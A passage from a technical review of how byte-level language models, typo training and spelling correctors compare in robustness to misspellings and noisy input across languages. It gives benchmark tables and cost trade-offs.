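The byte-level model had no advantage on typos in English but a clear one in Turkish, where words have many endings and a small error can change how a tokenizer splits the whole word. Over all 13 tests of noise, which also covered scanning errors and missing spaces, the byte-level model lost 18%, as did two other models, while the average model lost 22%. The test has only 40 basic questions per language, so differences of a few points mean little.

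The Chinese result is surprising because reading bytes should not help when a typist picks the wrong word from a menu. The bytes of two characters don't show that they sound alike. The models using the Qwen 3 and BLOOM tokenizers also lost 11% on these errors, so the byte-level model's advantage over the average probably has little to do with bytes.

The byte-level model answered 80% of the clean questions correctly, compared with an average of 84%. It was trained on less text, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens and a byte holds less text than a word piece. The computation it needs also differs between languages, since an average word takes 4.4 bytes in English and 7.7 in Farsi.

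### Newer byte-level models

Recent designs group bytes into longer units inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) uses a small model to predict each next byte and starts a new group, or patch, where the prediction is uncertain. The large network then runs once per patch, which averages about 4.5 bytes, so the full model uses a similar amount of compute to a subword model.

The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter version against two subword models of the same size on HellaSwag, an English test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. One subword model was trained on the same data, and the other, Llama 3.1, was trained on 16 times as much.

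| Test text | Subword, same data | Llama 3.1 | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| 10% of characters missing | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Average of five kinds of noise | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

Trained on the same data, the byte-level model scored 7.4 points higher than the subword model on average under noise, but only 4.4 points higher when characters were missing, the noise most like ordinary typos. Llama 3.1 matched the byte-level model's average with more training. The byte-level model also did better on clean text in several languages with little training data. In Bengali-to-English translation, for example, it scored 12.7 BLEU, compared with 4.7 for the subword model trained on the same data.

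Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved efficiency. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) combines the letters of each word into one vector. Its models, with up to 7 billion parameters, matched subword models on ordinary tasks, were much more robust to altered input, and trained almost twice as fast when learning a new language. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converts existing subword models to avoid training from scratch. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters handled several kinds of noise better than the original after the first stage of conversion, but lost some of that robustness in the second.

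Two other studies tested small models on noisy HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) introduced a new way of grouping bytes, which raised the average under noise from 30.8% to 31.6%. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reported an average over clean and noisy text of 29.0% for its new model and 27.7% for an ordinary transformer. Scores this close to guessing are weak evidence of how a capable model would cope with typos, and both tests were in English.

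*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps the tokenizer but adds information about the first 16 bytes of each token to the token's vector. This improved the standard benchmark scores of models with up to 800 million parameters. It might also help with typos, because the vectors for a misspelt word's fragments would include information about its letters, but the tokenizer would still split the word the same way.

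### Costs and combinations

| Method | Added delay | Training cost | Data needed for each language | Effect on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo training | None | Longer fine-tuning | An error generator; errors from another language help less | Usually small |
| Specialised corrector | An extra step before the task | 504 hours on eight GPUs for the largest Russian one | Human or artificial errors with corrections | Changes some correct words |
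| Language model as corrector | The model has to write out the whole text | None | None | Many unwanted changes in Russian in 2023 |
| Byte-level model | From almost none to 9.5 times as long | Pre-training or converting a model | Ordinary text | From slightly worse to better |

How much slower a byte-level model runs depends on the task. ByT5 took 6.4 to 9.5 times as long as mT5 on XNLI, where the input is long and the answer is a single digit, but the two took about the same time to write out a word's pronunciation. ByT5 also took a third longer to pre-train. Newer designs are faster. In *MambaByte* (2024), for example, a fast subword model drafts the text and a byte-level model checks it, which makes generation as fast as with a comparable subword model.

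For a developer who already has a working subword model, typo training usually needs the fewest resources of these options. Subword regularisation needs only slightly more and doesn't require an error model, but it lowered scores on clean English text. A byte-level model is most attractive when a developer is choosing a new model anyway, especially for a language whose words a tokenizer splits badly.

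Byte-level models also benefit from typo training. With missing letters in both the English training data and the test, ByT5 lost 8.2 points on XNLI, a smaller loss than with either a byte-level model or noisy training alone. *MANTa* (2022) found a similar benefit from fine-tuning on text with bytes deleted, replaced or inserted at 5, 10 or 15% of positions. ByT5 and the study's own byte-level model remained robust at every noise level, while the subword model T5 quickly got worse as the noise increased.

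Developers can also combine correction with typo training, since a corrector misses some errors and adds new ones. They could add artificial errors to their training data and then run it through the corrector, much as Shah and de Melo did to imitate bad autocorrection. The task model would then learn from the wrong words the corrector produces, including wrong endings in a language like Czech.
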